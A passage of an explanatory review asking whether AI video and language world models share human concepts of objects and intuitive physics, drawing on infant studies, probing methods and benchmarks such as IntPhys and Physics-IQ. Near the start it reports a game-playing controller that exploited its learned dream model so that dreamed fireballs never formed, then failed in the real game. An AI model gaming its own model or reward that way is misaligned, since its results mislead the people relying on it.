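# Whether AI World Models Can Share Human Concepts of Objects, Physics and Common Sense

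## World models and the human concepts they are compared with

A world model is a learned internal representation of the state of some part of the world and how it changes, which a system uses to predict or plan. People have something similar. Someone who sees a ball roll behind a sofa looks for it at the far end, because they take the ball to be a lasting object that keeps moving while out of sight. AI systems that predict video, text or the results of actions also form internal representations, and some now generate realistic video or guide robot arms. Nobody has settled whether those representations contain the concepts people would use for the same scenes, such as a lasting object, a solid wall or another person's mistaken belief.

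The idea of a world model is older than deep learning. The psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested in the 1940s that the mind builds small-scale models of reality and uses them to anticipate events, and by 1990 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber was pairing a neural network that predicts with another that acts. The term's current use in deep learning comes mostly from *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018), which describes a game-playing agent with three parts. A vision part compresses each frame of the game into a short list of numbers. A memory part takes that list and the agent's latest action and gives a probability distribution over the next list. A very small controller, with 867 adjustable numbers in the car-racing version, picks the action. Given only the compressed frame, the controller averaged 632 points and wobbled round the track. When it also received the memory part's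 internal state, it averaged 906, just above the 900 that counts as solving the game.

For a second game, in which monsters throw fireballs, Ha and Schmidhuber trained the controller entirely inside the memory part's predictions, which they called a dream, and then moved it to the real game. In early runs, the controller found ways of moving that stopped the dreamed fireballs from forming. With the dream's randomness at its lowest setting, the dreamed monsters never fired, and the controller survived 2,086 of a possible 2,100 time steps in the dream but only 193 in the real game, slightly worse than random play. With more randomness, the transfer worked, and the controller survived 918 time steps in the dream and 1,092 in the real game. A world model can therefore be accurate enough to be useful and still be wrong in the situations a planner will seek out.

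### When a network has a world model

Ha and Schmidhuber built their world model as a separate part, so they knew where it was. Most large networks have no such part. Oh (2026) notes in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* that researchers use the term "world model" inconsistently, both for explicit models that can be run forward step by step and for implicit regularities somewhere inside a trained network. Anyone who claims that a network has an implicit world model has to find it and then show that what they found is real.

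In a video, a ball rolls across a table, passes behind a screen and comes out the other side. An *encoder* is the part of a network that turns the frames into a *representation* (also called a latent), a pattern of perhaps many thousands of numbers. A *predictor* is the part that uses this representation to infer that of something missing, such as the next frames. If the video stops while the ball is behind the screen, do any of the numbers in the representation stand for where the ball is?

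Researchers usually use a *probe* to test whether a network represents the hidden ball's position. The experimenter collects many clips for which they know that position, records the network's numbers at the moment the ball is hidden, and fits a simple function (usually a weighted sum) from the numbers to the position. If the function also gives the right position on new clips, the numbers contain that information. An *intervention* tests whether the network uses it. The experimenter changes the numbers so that the probe would give a position further back, then lets the network continue. If the network relies on those numbers as the experimenter supposes, the ball should reappear later in its prediction.

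*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) turns this practice into a definition. In it, $W$ is the world (the real ball, table and screen), $\alpha$ is the camera that turns the world into data, $f_1$ is the part of the network that turns data into an internal state $Z$, and $f_2$ is the part that turns $Z$ into an output. A world model is a simplified description $M$ of the world, here the ball's position, together with two functions that produce it. A person uses $\varphi$ to get the position from the real scene, and the probe $g$ gets it from $Z$. The two results must agree, so that $\varphi = g \circ f_1 \circ \alpha$, at least to a good approximation. Both functions must also be simple. A complicated enough probe could work out the position by itself, and its success would then reflect the probe's computation rather than the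 network's.

This is still too easy to satisfy, so Li and colleagues add conditions. They call a world model *learned* only if an equally simple function could not have read it straight from the input data. Suppose the ball is a white disc of fixed size on a black background. Its position is then a weighted average over the pixels, which is a linear function of the image. If every ball also rolls at its own steady speed, two early frames determine where it will be later, again by a linear rule, whether or not a screen hides the ball. A linear probe could therefore find the hidden ball's position in a network that had learned nothing. Clips in which the ball may strike a block behind the screen would make a much better test. Li and colleagues give an example from language, where counts of which words occur near which others already contain a rough linear map of facts such as which capital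 belongs to which country. One check is to see whether a probe does as well on a random function as on the trained network.

A world model is *emergent*, in their usage, if it also cannot be read simply off the output. Coordinates found inside a network trained to print the ball's coordinates are therefore not emergent. A world model is *causal* if it affects what the network does. Their illustration is a 2017 network that OpenAI researchers trained to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. When the researchers held that neuron at one value, the network wrote favourable text, and at another value it wrote unfavourable text. The neuron did not determine which character came next, so it was only a partial model of the writer, and later researchers have questioned how much the network depended on it.

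The definition covers only the present state of the world. Li and colleagues leave the effects of actions for later work, though those effects are half of what Ha and Schmidhuber wanted to model. Accurate prediction is also not enough to meet the definition. A program could predict every position in noughts and crosses from a table of move sequences, but they would not say that it had a model of the game. By the same reasoning, a network called a "world model" and trained to predict video need not contain one. Li and colleagues also expect mixtures, such as Othello-GPT, a network trained on board-game moves that contains a readable representation of the board but still uses brittle shortcuts.

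### How the models learn

Experiments on shared concepts repeatedly use four training methods. None of them explicitly trains a network to represent objects, so if a network comes to represent a ball as an object that continues to exist over time, it is because that representation helped with some other task.

Meta's V-JEPA 2 learns to predict representations of video (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025). Each clip is cut into small blocks, two frames deep and 16 pixels square. Some blocks are removed, and an encoder processes the rest. A predictor takes the encoder's output, along with markers for the missing blocks, and predicts the representations of those blocks. Its targets come from a slowly updated copy of the encoder that processes the whole clip. Training minimises the absolute difference between prediction and target, but this error is not used directly to adjust the copy. Without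 such precautions, the encoder could give every clip the same representation, which would be perfectly predictable but useless. Assran and colleagues trained the model on over a million hours of video. They chose not to predict pixels because much of a scene's detail is unpredictable, such as the position of each blade of grass in a field, and a network that predicts representations can leave out such detail while keeping predictable features such as the path of a moving object. It may well work like that, but experiments have to test whether the network keeps the same things a person would. They then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of robot video, with the robot's actions as an added input, so that a robot arm could plan by comparing predicted outcomes.

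In *VideoMAE*, Tong, Song and colleagues (2022) hide 90 to 95 per cent of a video clip and train a network to predict the missing pixels, penalising the squared difference in pixel values. They hide the same places in every frame, so that each gap forms a tube through time. Otherwise the network could fill a gap by copying the same spot from the frame before, without any grasp of the scene. On a collection of clips sorted by type of motion, networks pretrained with tubes later classified 69.6 per cent correctly, against 61.5 per cent for networks pretrained with whole frames hidden. The hidden area is rather like a screen. When a ball rolls behind it and comes out the other side, the network has to fill in the motion between.

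Some models in NVIDIA's Cosmos family generate video the way language models generate text, by repeatedly predicting the next token and adding it to the sequence. These models, described in *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (NVIDIA, 2025), convert a clip into tokens from a fixed vocabulary of 64,000 and learn to give each token a high probability based on those before it. In the first stage of training, they are given one frame and predict the next 16. The 2025 platform also includes diffusion models, which start from noise and remove it a little at a time. *Cosmos 3* (NVIDIA, 2026) also generates video by removing noise, and uses next-token prediction for language.

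Language models learn by next-token prediction too, with words or pieces of words as the tokens. Given "the ball rolled behind the screen and came out on the other", the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training raises the probability of the one the writer used. Developers then usually train the model further on examples of good answers and on ratings of answers. A model trained on text alone learns about balls only from what people have written, and some of what people write about motion is false.

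### What infants expect of a hidden object

The human side of the comparison is less settled than AI papers sometimes suggest. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget, who first studied the question, observed that infants under about eight months do not search for a toy once it is hidden. He concluded that they lack *object permanence*, the expectation that hidden objects continue to exist, and that children develop it gradually by acting on things during their first two years. Infants who have begun to search still make an odd mistake. After finding a toy under box A several times, a ten-month-old may watch someone put it under box B and still reach for A.

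But an infant who believes a hidden toy still exists might fail to search for it, because removing a cover takes planning and motor control. Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman (1985) therefore measured how long infants looked at events in *Object permanence in five-month-old infants*. The infants first watched a screen swing back and forth through 180 degrees, like a drawbridge, until they lost interest (habituation). The experimenters then put a box behind the screen. In the possible event, the screen rose, hid the box and stopped when it reached it. In the impossible event, the screen kept swinging through the space where the box was. The infants looked reliably longer at the impossible event.

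The impossible event repeated the full swing that had already bored the infants, so a simple liking for new movements should have drawn them to the possible event, with its shorter swing. In a control experiment, with the box beside the screen and out of its way, infants showed no preference for the full swing. *Object Permanence in 3 1/2- and 4 1/2-Month-Old Infants* (Baillargeon, 1987) reported the same result for the older group and for the younger infants who had habituated quickly.

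Psychologists call the method *violation of expectation*. It compares responses to an impossible event with responses to a matched possible one. Baillargeon, Li and colleagues (2009), in *An Account of Infants' Physical Reasoning*, hold that longer looking at the impossible event shows, given suitable controls, that infants have the relevant expectation, notice the violation and are surprised by it, though surprise here can simply mean heightened attention. AI researchers have since adapted the method into surprise scores for video models. The drawbridge test involves two expectations, since the infant has to keep the box in mind and also expect that one solid thing cannot pass through another. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Object Permanence in World Models*, test video generators for permanence and solidity separately, which is sensible because a system could keep track of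 the box and still let the screen pass through it.

Elizabeth Spelke and others developed the theory of *core knowledge* from results like these. It holds that infants have a few specialised systems, including one for objects, that work very early in life and provide the basis for later learning. Spelke, Katz and colleagues (1994) found in *Early knowledge of object motion* that infants of 6 and 10 months expect a hidden moving object to follow a continuous path and not pass through obstacles. Infants of 4 and 6 months gave no sign of expecting the path to be *smooth*, like that of a freely rolling ball. So even on the core-knowledge account, the early object concept includes continuity but not inertia.

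Some researchers doubt that looking times show any of this. In *Object Permanence in Five-and-a-Half-Month-Old Infants?*, Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling (2000) revisited the drawbridge experiment and varied what the infants saw first. They habituated each of 36 infants to one of three displays: the full swing with no block, the short swing up to a block, or the full swing apparently through the block. All the infants then saw these three events and a short swing with no block. The researchers concluded that what was new or familiar to each infant explained the looking times, without any need for beliefs about hidden blocks. Infants often prefer to keep looking at something they have not finished taking in, so a lingering preference for the familiar full swing could produce the 1985 result.

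The familiarity account is a serious objection to that experiment. It fits less well with Baillargeon's finding that, among the youngest infants, the quick habituators were the ones who looked longer at the impossible event, since they had the least reason to prefer a familiar one. Experiments with quite different displays also suggest early object permanence, and a familiarity account has to explain each of them separately. Some psychologists take a middle position, that young infants represent hidden objects well enough to react to an event but too weakly to guide a search. There is still no consensus on the age at which object permanence appears, but the method matters more than the age for a comparison with AI. Novelty, familiarity and expectation all affect how long an infant looks, so looking time alone can't show which of them was responsible. A video model's surprise is also a single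 number and has the same weakness.

### Physics engines, rules of thumb and false physics

Peter Battaglia, Jessica Hamrick and Joshua Tenenbaum proposed in *Simulation as an Engine of Physical Scene Understanding* (2013) that the mind runs something like the physics engine of a video game. On their account, when you judge whether a stack of blocks will fall, your mind starts with a slightly uncertain estimate of where each block is. It draws several possible arrangements from that estimate, simulates each one with approximate mechanics, and takes the share of runs in which the stack falls as its answer. People's judgements of pictured towers closely matched such a model, including its mistakes. For example, a barely balanced tower looks as if it will fall, because most slightly different towers would. The same model could also answer other questions, such as which way the blocks will fall,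 which counts against explaining people's judgements by a rule of thumb for a single task, such as "tall stacks fall".

Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus, in *The Scope and Limits of Simulation in Automated Reasoning* (2016), objected that much physical reasoning cannot work by simulation. A simulation needs shapes, masses and positions, but a person who knows none of these can still use a general rule about closed containers to say that the keys in a zipped bag will be there after a bumpy walk. Ethan Ludwin-Peery and colleagues added experimental evidence for this side in *Broken Physics* (2020). They showed people short videos of physical scenes and found that they rated two events happening together as more probable than one of them alone. This could not happen if people answered by counting simulated runs, because every run that contains both events contains each of them.

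There is evidence from some tasks that people simulate physical events, and from others that they rely on rules of thumb. The same person could well simulate a tower and use a rule for a bag. Which method people use affects what researchers should look for in a network. If people simulate, a network that shares their concepts should represent something like positions and velocities and update them over time. If people rely on rules of thumb, a network might match their answers perfectly without representing these quantities, and their absence would not make it less humanlike.

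People's intuitions about physics are also sometimes wrong. In *Curvilinear Motion in the Absence of External Forces* (1980), Michael McCloskey, Alfonso Caramazza and Bert Green asked university students to draw the path of a ball after it shoots out of a curved tube lying flat. The ball goes straight because nothing pushes it sideways once it has left the tube, but many students drew a path that kept curving. Over half of those tested, including many who had taken physics courses, had striking misconceptions about problems of this kind. McCloskey later worked with Allyson Washburn and Linda Felch on the "straight-down belief", which many people hold, that a ball dropped by someone walking will land directly below the point where it was released. In fact the ball keeps the walker's forward speed and lands further on. McCloskey argued that people hold something like the medieval theory of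 impetus, in which a moving object carries a stock of motion that gradually runs out.

People's errors depend on how the question is presented. Mary Kaiser, Dennis Proffitt and Kenneth Anderson (1985) found that people who saw the ball's possible paths as moving displays picked the right one more often than people who saw still drawings. A person can therefore have a false theory of motion but still perceive it fairly well, so "the human concept" of how a ball moves could mean at least the theory or the perception.

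Matching people is therefore a different goal from matching reality. A video model trained on real footage should predict that the ball leaves the tube in a straight line, which is correct but not what many students expect. A model that predicted a curved path would match those students better but be worse at physics. For the drawbridge or the ball behind the screen, the two goals coincide, which is convenient but creates some risk that an experimenter will measure one and report the other.

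### Three senses of sharing a concept

Sharing a concept with someone can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

The least demanding way to share a concept is to *give the same answers*. For example, a person and a model both predict that a ball will come out from behind a screen unless a wall is in the way. Testing this takes a wide range of cases, including some unlike anything in the training data. Some should be cases that people get wrong, because otherwise the test can't distinguish a model that answers as people do from one that is just accurate. Where people disagree, as they do about common sense, researchers also have to specify which people they are comparing the model with. Such agreement is useful, but it is weak evidence of how the model reaches its answers, as the noughts-and-crosses table shows.

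A model can also *group things as people do*. Most people would group a ball passing behind a screen with a train passing through a tunnel rather than with a ball that bursts, even though the two balls look more alike. To test this, researchers collect many similarity judgements from people and compare them with distances between the model's representations of the same items. The items must vary enough to rule out agreement based on colour or background. Even good agreement shows only that the overall arrangement is similar, because two systems could sort a thousand clips the same way without either having any single quantity that represents the hidden ball.

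The strongest sense is *using a corresponding internal variable*, meaning that something in the network plays the part that the ball's continued position plays in a person's thinking. The variable changes as the hidden ball moves, and the network's later predictions depend on it. This sense matters most to anyone who hopes to read a system's predictions from its internals. It is partly independent of the first sense, since a network could have an excellent position variable and still disagree with people about tubes because the people are wrong.

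A successful probe is a first step towards showing this, but it is not enough. The position may already have been readable from the early frames. The probe may also have picked up something that only correlates with position. If every ball in the test clips rolls at the same speed, the probe could do just as well by reading a count of the time since the ball vanished. Testing it on clips with different speeds would expose this. Finally, the network may never use the information the probe reads. Li and colleagues illustrate this possibility with a state split into two halves, where the first half contains the world model and the rest of the network uses only the second. Because the state contains thousands of numbers, some weighted sum of them will often fit a simple fact about the scene, whether or not anything downstream depends on that sum.

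Testing what a variable inside a model does therefore requires changing it and stating the expected result in advance. If a variable seems to encode the position of a ball passing behind a screen, moving that position back by a set amount should make the ball emerge a predicted number of frames later, with its colour, the screen and the table unchanged. If the whole picture degrades instead, the intervention has disrupted the model without showing what the variable does. A null result is also hard to interpret. In a transformer, the usual design for large models, many layers can read and write the same information, so a change at one layer may have no effect because other layers still have the original.

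Even a clear result would show only which variables the network represents, not whether people represent the same ones. The evidence about people comes from looking times, drawings and judgements about block towers, and psychologists still disagree about which variables it reveals.

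## Everyday physics, tested by surprise

Violation-of-expectation experiments infer an infant's surprise from whether the infant looks longer at one event than at another. Most tests of intuitive physics in video models use prediction error instead. The model predicts what comes next, and researchers measure how far the video departs from the prediction. Surprise in this sense means less than it does for a person, because anything the model fails to predict can make the error large, including a change of light or a tree moving in the wind.

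### How a pair of clips becomes a score

Two clips begin with the same ball rolling behind the same screen. In the possible clip, it comes out at the far side. In the impossible clip, it never comes out, although nothing is there to stop it. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, scored V-JEPA, the predecessor of V-JEPA 2, on pairs like this. They slid a window of 16 frames, about two seconds of video, along each clip. The encoder $f$ turns the first $C$ frames of the window into a representation, and the predictor $p$ infers from it the representation of the remaining $M$ frames. A second encoder $g$ processes the whole window and gives a representation of what those $M$ frames really contained. For a window that starts at frame $t$ of the clip $V$, the error is the absolute difference between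 the two, counting only the last $M$ frames:

$$e_t = \lVert\, p(f(V_{t:t+C})) - g(V_{t:t+C+M}) \,\rVert_1$$

The average of $e_t$ over all the windows is the clip's error, $E$. The surprise score for the pair is

$$S = E(\text{impossible}) - E(\text{possible}).$$

If $S$ is above zero, the model has picked the right clip. Guessing would be right half the time.

Suppose each clip has four windows. The errors for the possible clip are 0.55, 0.56, 0.57 and 0.56, so $E$ is 0.56. The errors for the impossible clip are 0.55, 0.56, 0.61 and 0.56, so $E$ is 0.57. The impossible clip's error is highest in the third window, when the ball should have come out. $S$ is 0.01, and the model gets the pair right.

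These numbers are invented, but the real ones are about as close together. On 60 pairs that test object permanence, V-JEPA's average error was 0.57 for the impossible clips and 0.56 for the possible ones, and the mean of $S$ was 0.0078. Errors on the possible clips varied by more than that, with a standard deviation of 0.016. A possible clip that is hard to predict can therefore have a larger error than an impossible clip that is easy to predict, so $S$ is meaningful only because the clips in a pair are otherwise the same. Garrido and colleagues did better at judging a clip without its partner when they used the largest error in any window (0.61 against 0.57 in the invented example), since a violation is usually brief.

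Good benchmarks group their clips in matched sets of four. In one scene from *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025), a ball rolls down a path with or without a brick in it, and either stays on course or bounces away. Staying on course is possible only without the brick, and bouncing away is possible only with it. A model whose error is larger whenever a ball changes direction, whether or not there is a brick, will get the pair without the brick right and the pair with it wrong, which is no better than guessing. In the drawbridge experiment, the box placed out of the screen's way served as a similar control.

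### Learning to expect objects from video

In 2022, before V-JEPA, Luis Piloto and colleagues at DeepMind applied the same method to PLATO, a model they designed with infant research in mind. The researchers supplied masks that marked which pixels belonged to which object, so PLATO did not have to discover that a scene contains objects. It learned a separate code for each object and predicted how the codes would change. Its errors were larger for violations of several physical concepts, and this depended heavily on the separate codes. Part of what core-knowledge theorists attribute to infants was thus built into PLATO, and the study did not show what a network would learn from video alone.

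Garrido and colleagues studied that question using V-JEPA and three benchmarks. IntPhys and GRASP contain simulated scenes, and InfLevel-lab contains film of real objects. Their most important comparison was with untrained networks of the same design, which had random weights. If an untrained network does well, the clips can be told apart without any learned knowledge of physics. They also tested VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, and two language models that accept video, Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The language models do not predict video, so the researchers showed them both clips and asked which was impossible.

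V-JEPA picked the impossible clip in 98 per cent of pairs on IntPhys, 66 per cent on GRASP and 62 per cent on InfLevel-lab. The other models were only slightly better than untrained networks. Gemini called both clips plausible, or otherwise did not choose, in 10 to 15 per cent of cases, which the researchers counted as errors.

The average combines very different results for different concepts. The following figures from Garrido and colleagues are for a somewhat smaller V-JEPA, which they trained five times on instructional videos and compared with 20 untrained networks.

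| Concept | Benchmark | Trained (% correct) | Untrained (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object permanence | IntPhys | 85.7 | 51.4 |
| Continuity of path | IntPhys | 86.3 | 51.2 |
| Constancy of shape | IntPhys | 83.7 | 51.7 |
| Support | GRASP | 98.1 | 58.4 |
| Gravity | GRASP | 74.9 | 55.3 |
| Object permanence | GRASP | 70.7 | 54.1 |
| Continuity of path | GRASP | 65.0 | 55.0 |
| Inertia | GRASP | 62.0 | 54.3 |
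| Object permanence | InfLevel-lab | 72.1 | 52.5 |

Training did not significantly improve V-JEPA's results on solidity, collision or colour constancy on GRASP. So V-JEPA does best on what a single object does by itself and worst on what happens when two objects interact. Training also did not improve its results on solidity or gravity on InfLevel-lab, but this is weak evidence about its grasp of those concepts. The clips there depend on an earlier one that shows, for example, whether a cup has a bottom, and V-JEPA's memory does not extend that far back.

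For each concept, the researchers used whichever number of context frames gave the best score, which made all the models look better. A single setting for every concept would be a fairer comparison with infants, who aren't told which concept an experiment is about. When the researchers tried this, V-JEPA lost a little accuracy but stayed above chance.

People also make mistakes on these clips. On the private test set of IntPhys, crowd workers chose the wrong clip of a pair 12.5 per cent of the time for object permanence and 30 per cent for continuity. The largest V-JEPA was wrong less than 0.3 per cent of the time on both. The gap was much smaller when the model judged clips singly. Its error rate was then 19 per cent against 24 for people on permanence, and 30 against 38 on continuity. When the break in continuity happened behind a screen, both people and the model were close to chance.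 Adults have object permanence, so their errors must have had causes other than lacking the concept, such as inattention or a poor view of the event. A model's errors can have other causes too, and a model can match or beat the human error rate without having the human concept.

V-JEPA's performance depended heavily on its training videos. It scored almost at chance after training on clips of hand movements, such as someone uncovering something, and did best after training on instructional videos. Even 128 hours of instructional video were enough for over 70 per cent accuracy on every concept in IntPhys, and a network with only 115 million parameters scored above 85 per cent overall when trained on the full collection. Garrido and colleagues conclude that a network can acquire intuitive physics without built-in core knowledge. Their results support that for IntPhys but are much weaker evidence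 about infants, because the network trained on 128 hours of video went through them repeatedly, until it had processed the equivalent of 30 years of video.

### Harder scenes

IntPhys has plain scenes and a fixed camera. To make a harder test, Bordes and colleagues built 1,416 clips in a game engine, with realistic lighting, cluttered backgrounds and, in many clips, a moving camera. The camera may turn away from an object and back again, and objects often stay hidden for longer than in earlier benchmarks. The clips test permanence, solidity, continuity and whether objects keep their properties. Three people rated each clip for plausibility after watching ten clips in which nothing impossible happened, and the majority rating counted.

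| | IntPhys (% correct) | IntPhys 2, main set (% correct) | IntPhys 2, held-out set (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 96.4 | 92.4 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2 | 57.5 | 56.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4 | 55.6 | 56.1 |
| V-JEPA | 98.3 | 53.8 | 54.7 |
| VideoMAEv2 | 59.4 | 53.8 | 53.5 |
| GPT-4o | – | 53.8 | 53.2 |
| Cosmos (4 billion parameters) | 85.4 | 49.4 | 48.8 |

The main-set scores are each model's best after about a dozen runs with different settings, so even the few points above 50 overstate the models' performance. All the models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the table does not describe current systems.

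V-JEPA's fall from 98 to 54 per cent is hard to reconcile with a general concept of a lasting object. A person who expects a ball to persist on a bare floor also expects it to persist in a furnished room. Bordes and colleagues suspect that limited memory explains much of the fall, since V-JEPA processes clips of only a few seconds. The moving camera is probably not the main cause, because both V-JEPA models scored somewhat better with it than without it. However, the two sets of scenes also differed in other ways.

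The table also weakens Garrido and colleagues' earlier conclusion that V-JEPA succeeded because it predicts representations instead of pixels. Bordes and colleagues class Cosmos with the pixel predictors because it predicts a compressed code designed for reconstructing the picture. Yet Cosmos scored 85 per cent on IntPhys, almost as much as V-JEPA 2. So what a model predicts may matter less than VideoMAEv2's poor result suggested. VideoMAEv2 was trained to fill gaps in a clip, not to predict the future, which could explain much of its disadvantage, although V-JEPA was trained to fill gaps too.

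### Where in the picture the error is

A score that averages over the whole picture can be positive even when the extra error is not at the violation. For example, the ball may vanish on the left while the error is larger on the right, and $S$ may still be positive. Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, therefore used a local score that measures the error only where and when the violation is visible. In each frame, the violation covers the pixels where the outlines of the objects differ between the two clips. The local score averages the error over the small blocks of video that overlap those pixels, and the global score averages it over every block the model predicts.

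They tried both scores on the clips Piloto's team made for PLATO. The model was a small V-JEPA they had trained on video from children's head-mounted cameras, stopped at step 10,000 of 83,250. The two scores disagreed on 28.7 per cent of the 150 pairs. The model got 24 pairs right only by the local score and 19 only by the global score, while it got 47 right by both and 60 wrong by both. In one pair, the local score was 0.0691 but the global score was −0.0169, because errors elsewhere in the picture outweighed a correct response to the violation. In another, the local score was −0.0318, but a standard evaluation would have counted the pair as a success because the global score was barely positive, at 0.0007.

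By the same counts, the model was right on 71 pairs with the local score and 66 with the global score, slightly worse than guessing in both cases. So the 28.7 per cent is a reason to be careful with the method, but the scores might not disagree as often in a model that passes the test.

Agreement between the two scores is not a sign of knowledge either. It was about 89 per cent before training, when the network's weights were random, fell to about 59 per cent at step 12,000 and returned to about 89 per cent by the end. Accuracy on these clips was still near 50 per cent at the end, and the scores often agreed because both were wrong. On pairs that both scores got right, the average local score grew steadily during training, so the network's error became more concentrated on the violation in those cases.

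Local scoring did not always raise accuracy. On continuity, it lowered the accuracy of a model trained on a different set of children's videos from about 80 per cent to 54, which suggests that much of the model's apparent success came from errors elsewhere in the picture or at other times. It raised the accuracy of the largest original V-JEPA from about 68 per cent to 73. On inertia, all four models in the comparison were below 50 per cent with either scoring method.

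Local scores also have a weakness. In one IntPhys pair, three of the four models had a larger error at the site of the violation for the *possible* clip than for the impossible one. Xu and Cai suggest, but have not tested, that this is because the possible clip shows a moving object there, which is harder to predict than the empty floor in the impossible clip. If they are right, an object's disappearance can lower the error at the moment when a person would be most surprised.

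### Video from children's heads

Infants learn about objects without watching millions of internet clips, so perhaps models need the kind of video that infants see. In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) trained V-JEPA on SAYCam, which contains 472 hours of video from three children who wore head cameras for about two hours a week between the ages of 6 and 32 months. The model scored 50 per cent accuracy on IntPhys 2, compared with 52 per cent for V-JEPA 2, which had thousands of times as much training video. A VideoMAE trained on SAYCam scored 53 per cent, and the V-JEPA that Garrido and colleagues had trained on 128 hours of instructional video scored 54 per cent.

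Su and colleagues infer that more video, or more childlike video, may not be enough for current designs. They suggest that children also learn by comparing what they see with how they move, and that models may need data about actions. The hypothesis is reasonable, but their experiment doesn't test it. All four models failed IntPhys 2, which was too hard to show whether one kind of training video was better than another.

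Xu and Cai's comparison used easier clips. They trained their small model on recordings from BabyView, a collection of about 868 hours of video from children between 6 and 36 months old. By the end of training, the model still scored near 50 per cent on the PLATO clips and only in the mid-50s on IntPhys. The large V-JEPA models trained on internet video did better, but they had several times as many parameters and processed over a hundred times as many clips.

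The amount of training could explain much of this. Xu and Cai estimate that the BabyView model processed about 1,500 hours of video, counting repeats, and the SAYCam model about 260 hours, less than one pass through the collection. Garrido and colleagues' model scored over 70 per cent on IntPhys after training on 128 hours of instructional video, repeated for the equivalent of about 260,000 hours. A fair test of children's video would repeat it as many times, which neither group did. The results so far show that a child's viewpoint does not make up for a short training run, but they leave open whether watching could be enough.

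### Videos that models generate

Researchers can test a model that generates video more directly, by having it continue a real clip and comparing the continuation with what happened. Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025), in *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, filmed 66 set-ups for a benchmark called Physics-IQ. In one, a row of dominoes falls, but a rubber duck stands in the middle. They filmed each set-up twice from three angles, for eight seconds. The model receives the first three seconds, or just their last frame, usually with a written description, and generates the next five.

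The score combines four comparisons with the real footage: where things move, where and when they move, how much they move in each place, and how far the pixels differ. The first comparison divides the area where both videos contain movement by the area where at least one does. Two real takes of the same set-up reach only 0.68 on this measure because real events never unfold in exactly the same way twice. The final scale therefore counts the agreement between real takes as 100.

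The best of the eight models, a version of Google's VideoPoet that receives several frames, scored 29.5. OpenAI's Sora came last with 10.0, although its videos looked the most real. When asked to pick the generated video from a pair, Gemini 1.5 Pro was right 55.6 per cent of the time for Sora and 86.9 per cent for a version of Google's Lumiere. The correlation between physical understanding and visual realism was −0.46 and not significant ($p = 0.249$), and eight models are too few to rule out even a fairly strong relationship. The results therefore do not establish Motamed and colleagues' conclusion that the two are unrelated. Sora also lost points for often cutting to another camera angle, which is unrelated to physics.

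Individual failures are better evidence that a video can look right and be physically wrong. The video generator Runway Gen 3 was given a scene of a burning match about to enter a glass of water. It produced convincing frames of an impossible event, in which a candle appeared as the flame touched the water and the match lit it.

Physics-IQ scores also depended on flaws in the test itself. *Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, 2026) audited the 198 test clips and found unclear descriptions for 69 and irrelevant movement in the footage of 59. For example, the description of a tennis ball rolling out of a pipe towards a rubber duck omitted the ball's speed, which can't be judged from a still frame. The team rewrote the descriptions, removed the irrelevant movement and changed the scoring so that every clip counts equally. When they scored videos from six newer models on both versions,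 Wan 2.2 fell from first place to third, and the rank correlation between the versions was 0.46, where 1 would mean an identical order. Better descriptions helped Sora 2 the most, largely because they reduced its unwanted camera movement. Some of what had looked like bad physics was therefore a failure to follow instructions. Sora 2 also did notably worse in April 2026 than in October 2025, so a commercial model's score holds only for the date of the test.

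A model may also contain good information that doesn't show in its bad output. Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, looked for such information in three diffusion models. They ran the generating process backwards, from each clip to noise, and recorded the model's internal states along the way. They then trained linear probes on these states to tell possible clips from impossible ones in IntPhys and InfLevel. For single clips, the probes on one small model, Wan-1.3B, averaged 81 per cent, and the same kind of probe on a version of V-JEPA 2 averaged 71 per cent. Probes on the compressed video that the diffusion models take as input did no better than chance, so the models' own processing had made the difference readable by the probes.

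A probe of this kind has an advantage over a surprise score because it learns from labelled examples of impossible events. It can use any regularity that separates the two sets of clips in that benchmark, even one unrelated to physics. Esmati and colleagues also added noise to one layer at a time during generation and found that the probe rated many of the videos as less plausible. But noise can spoil a video in many ways, and they used the probe itself to judge the damage. They describe their evidence as mostly correlational. It shows that a poor Physics-IQ score does not prove that a generator lacks the information, but they did not measure a gap between what a model represents and what it generates for the same scenes.

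### From surprise to a concept

If $S$ is positive across many clips matched in fours, the model's predictions depend on how the parts of the event fit together, such as the brick and the ball's path. This is evidence that the model shares the concept in the least demanding sense, giving the same answer as a person, but it does not show which expectation produced the answer. A ball that never comes out from behind a screen violates object permanence, but it also violates a cruder rule that whatever goes in at one side comes out at the other. Clips in which something keeps the ball hidden, such as a wall behind the screen, would distinguish between these expectations.

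Another useful test compares a violation with an equally abrupt change that leaves the object's path intact. *LeWorldModel* (2026) allows this comparison in three simulated control tasks, where an object either changes colour without warning or jumps to a random place. The model's error was consistently higher for jumps than for undisturbed runs, so it does respond to the jumps. If its error is also higher for jumps than for colour changes, it is less likely to be responding only to sudden change, although a jump may also alter more of the picture.

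A score near chance is harder to interpret than a high one. On IntPhys 2, V-JEPA may no longer represent a hidden object by the time the violation happens, or it may encode the object's position in only a few of the many numbers in its representation. In the second case, a wrong prediction about the object would barely change the error, which is averaged over all the numbers. $S$ would be about the same either way, so researchers have to examine the representation to tell the two cases apart.

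## What video models keep of a hidden object

Suppose a ball rolls across a table and behind a screen. A system *tracks* the ball if it follows it to the edge of the screen, and *remembers* it if it keeps some information about the ball once it is out of sight. The system has *object permanence* if it expects the ball to still be behind the screen, further along its path. A system can have one of these abilities without the next. For example, a security log that records a ball at 10.02 is a memory of the ball, but it contains no expectation about where the ball is at 10.05.

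A moving container makes the task harder. If someone drops the ball into a box, closes the lid and slides the box along the table, the ball moves with the box, so it is neither where it was last visible nor on its old path.

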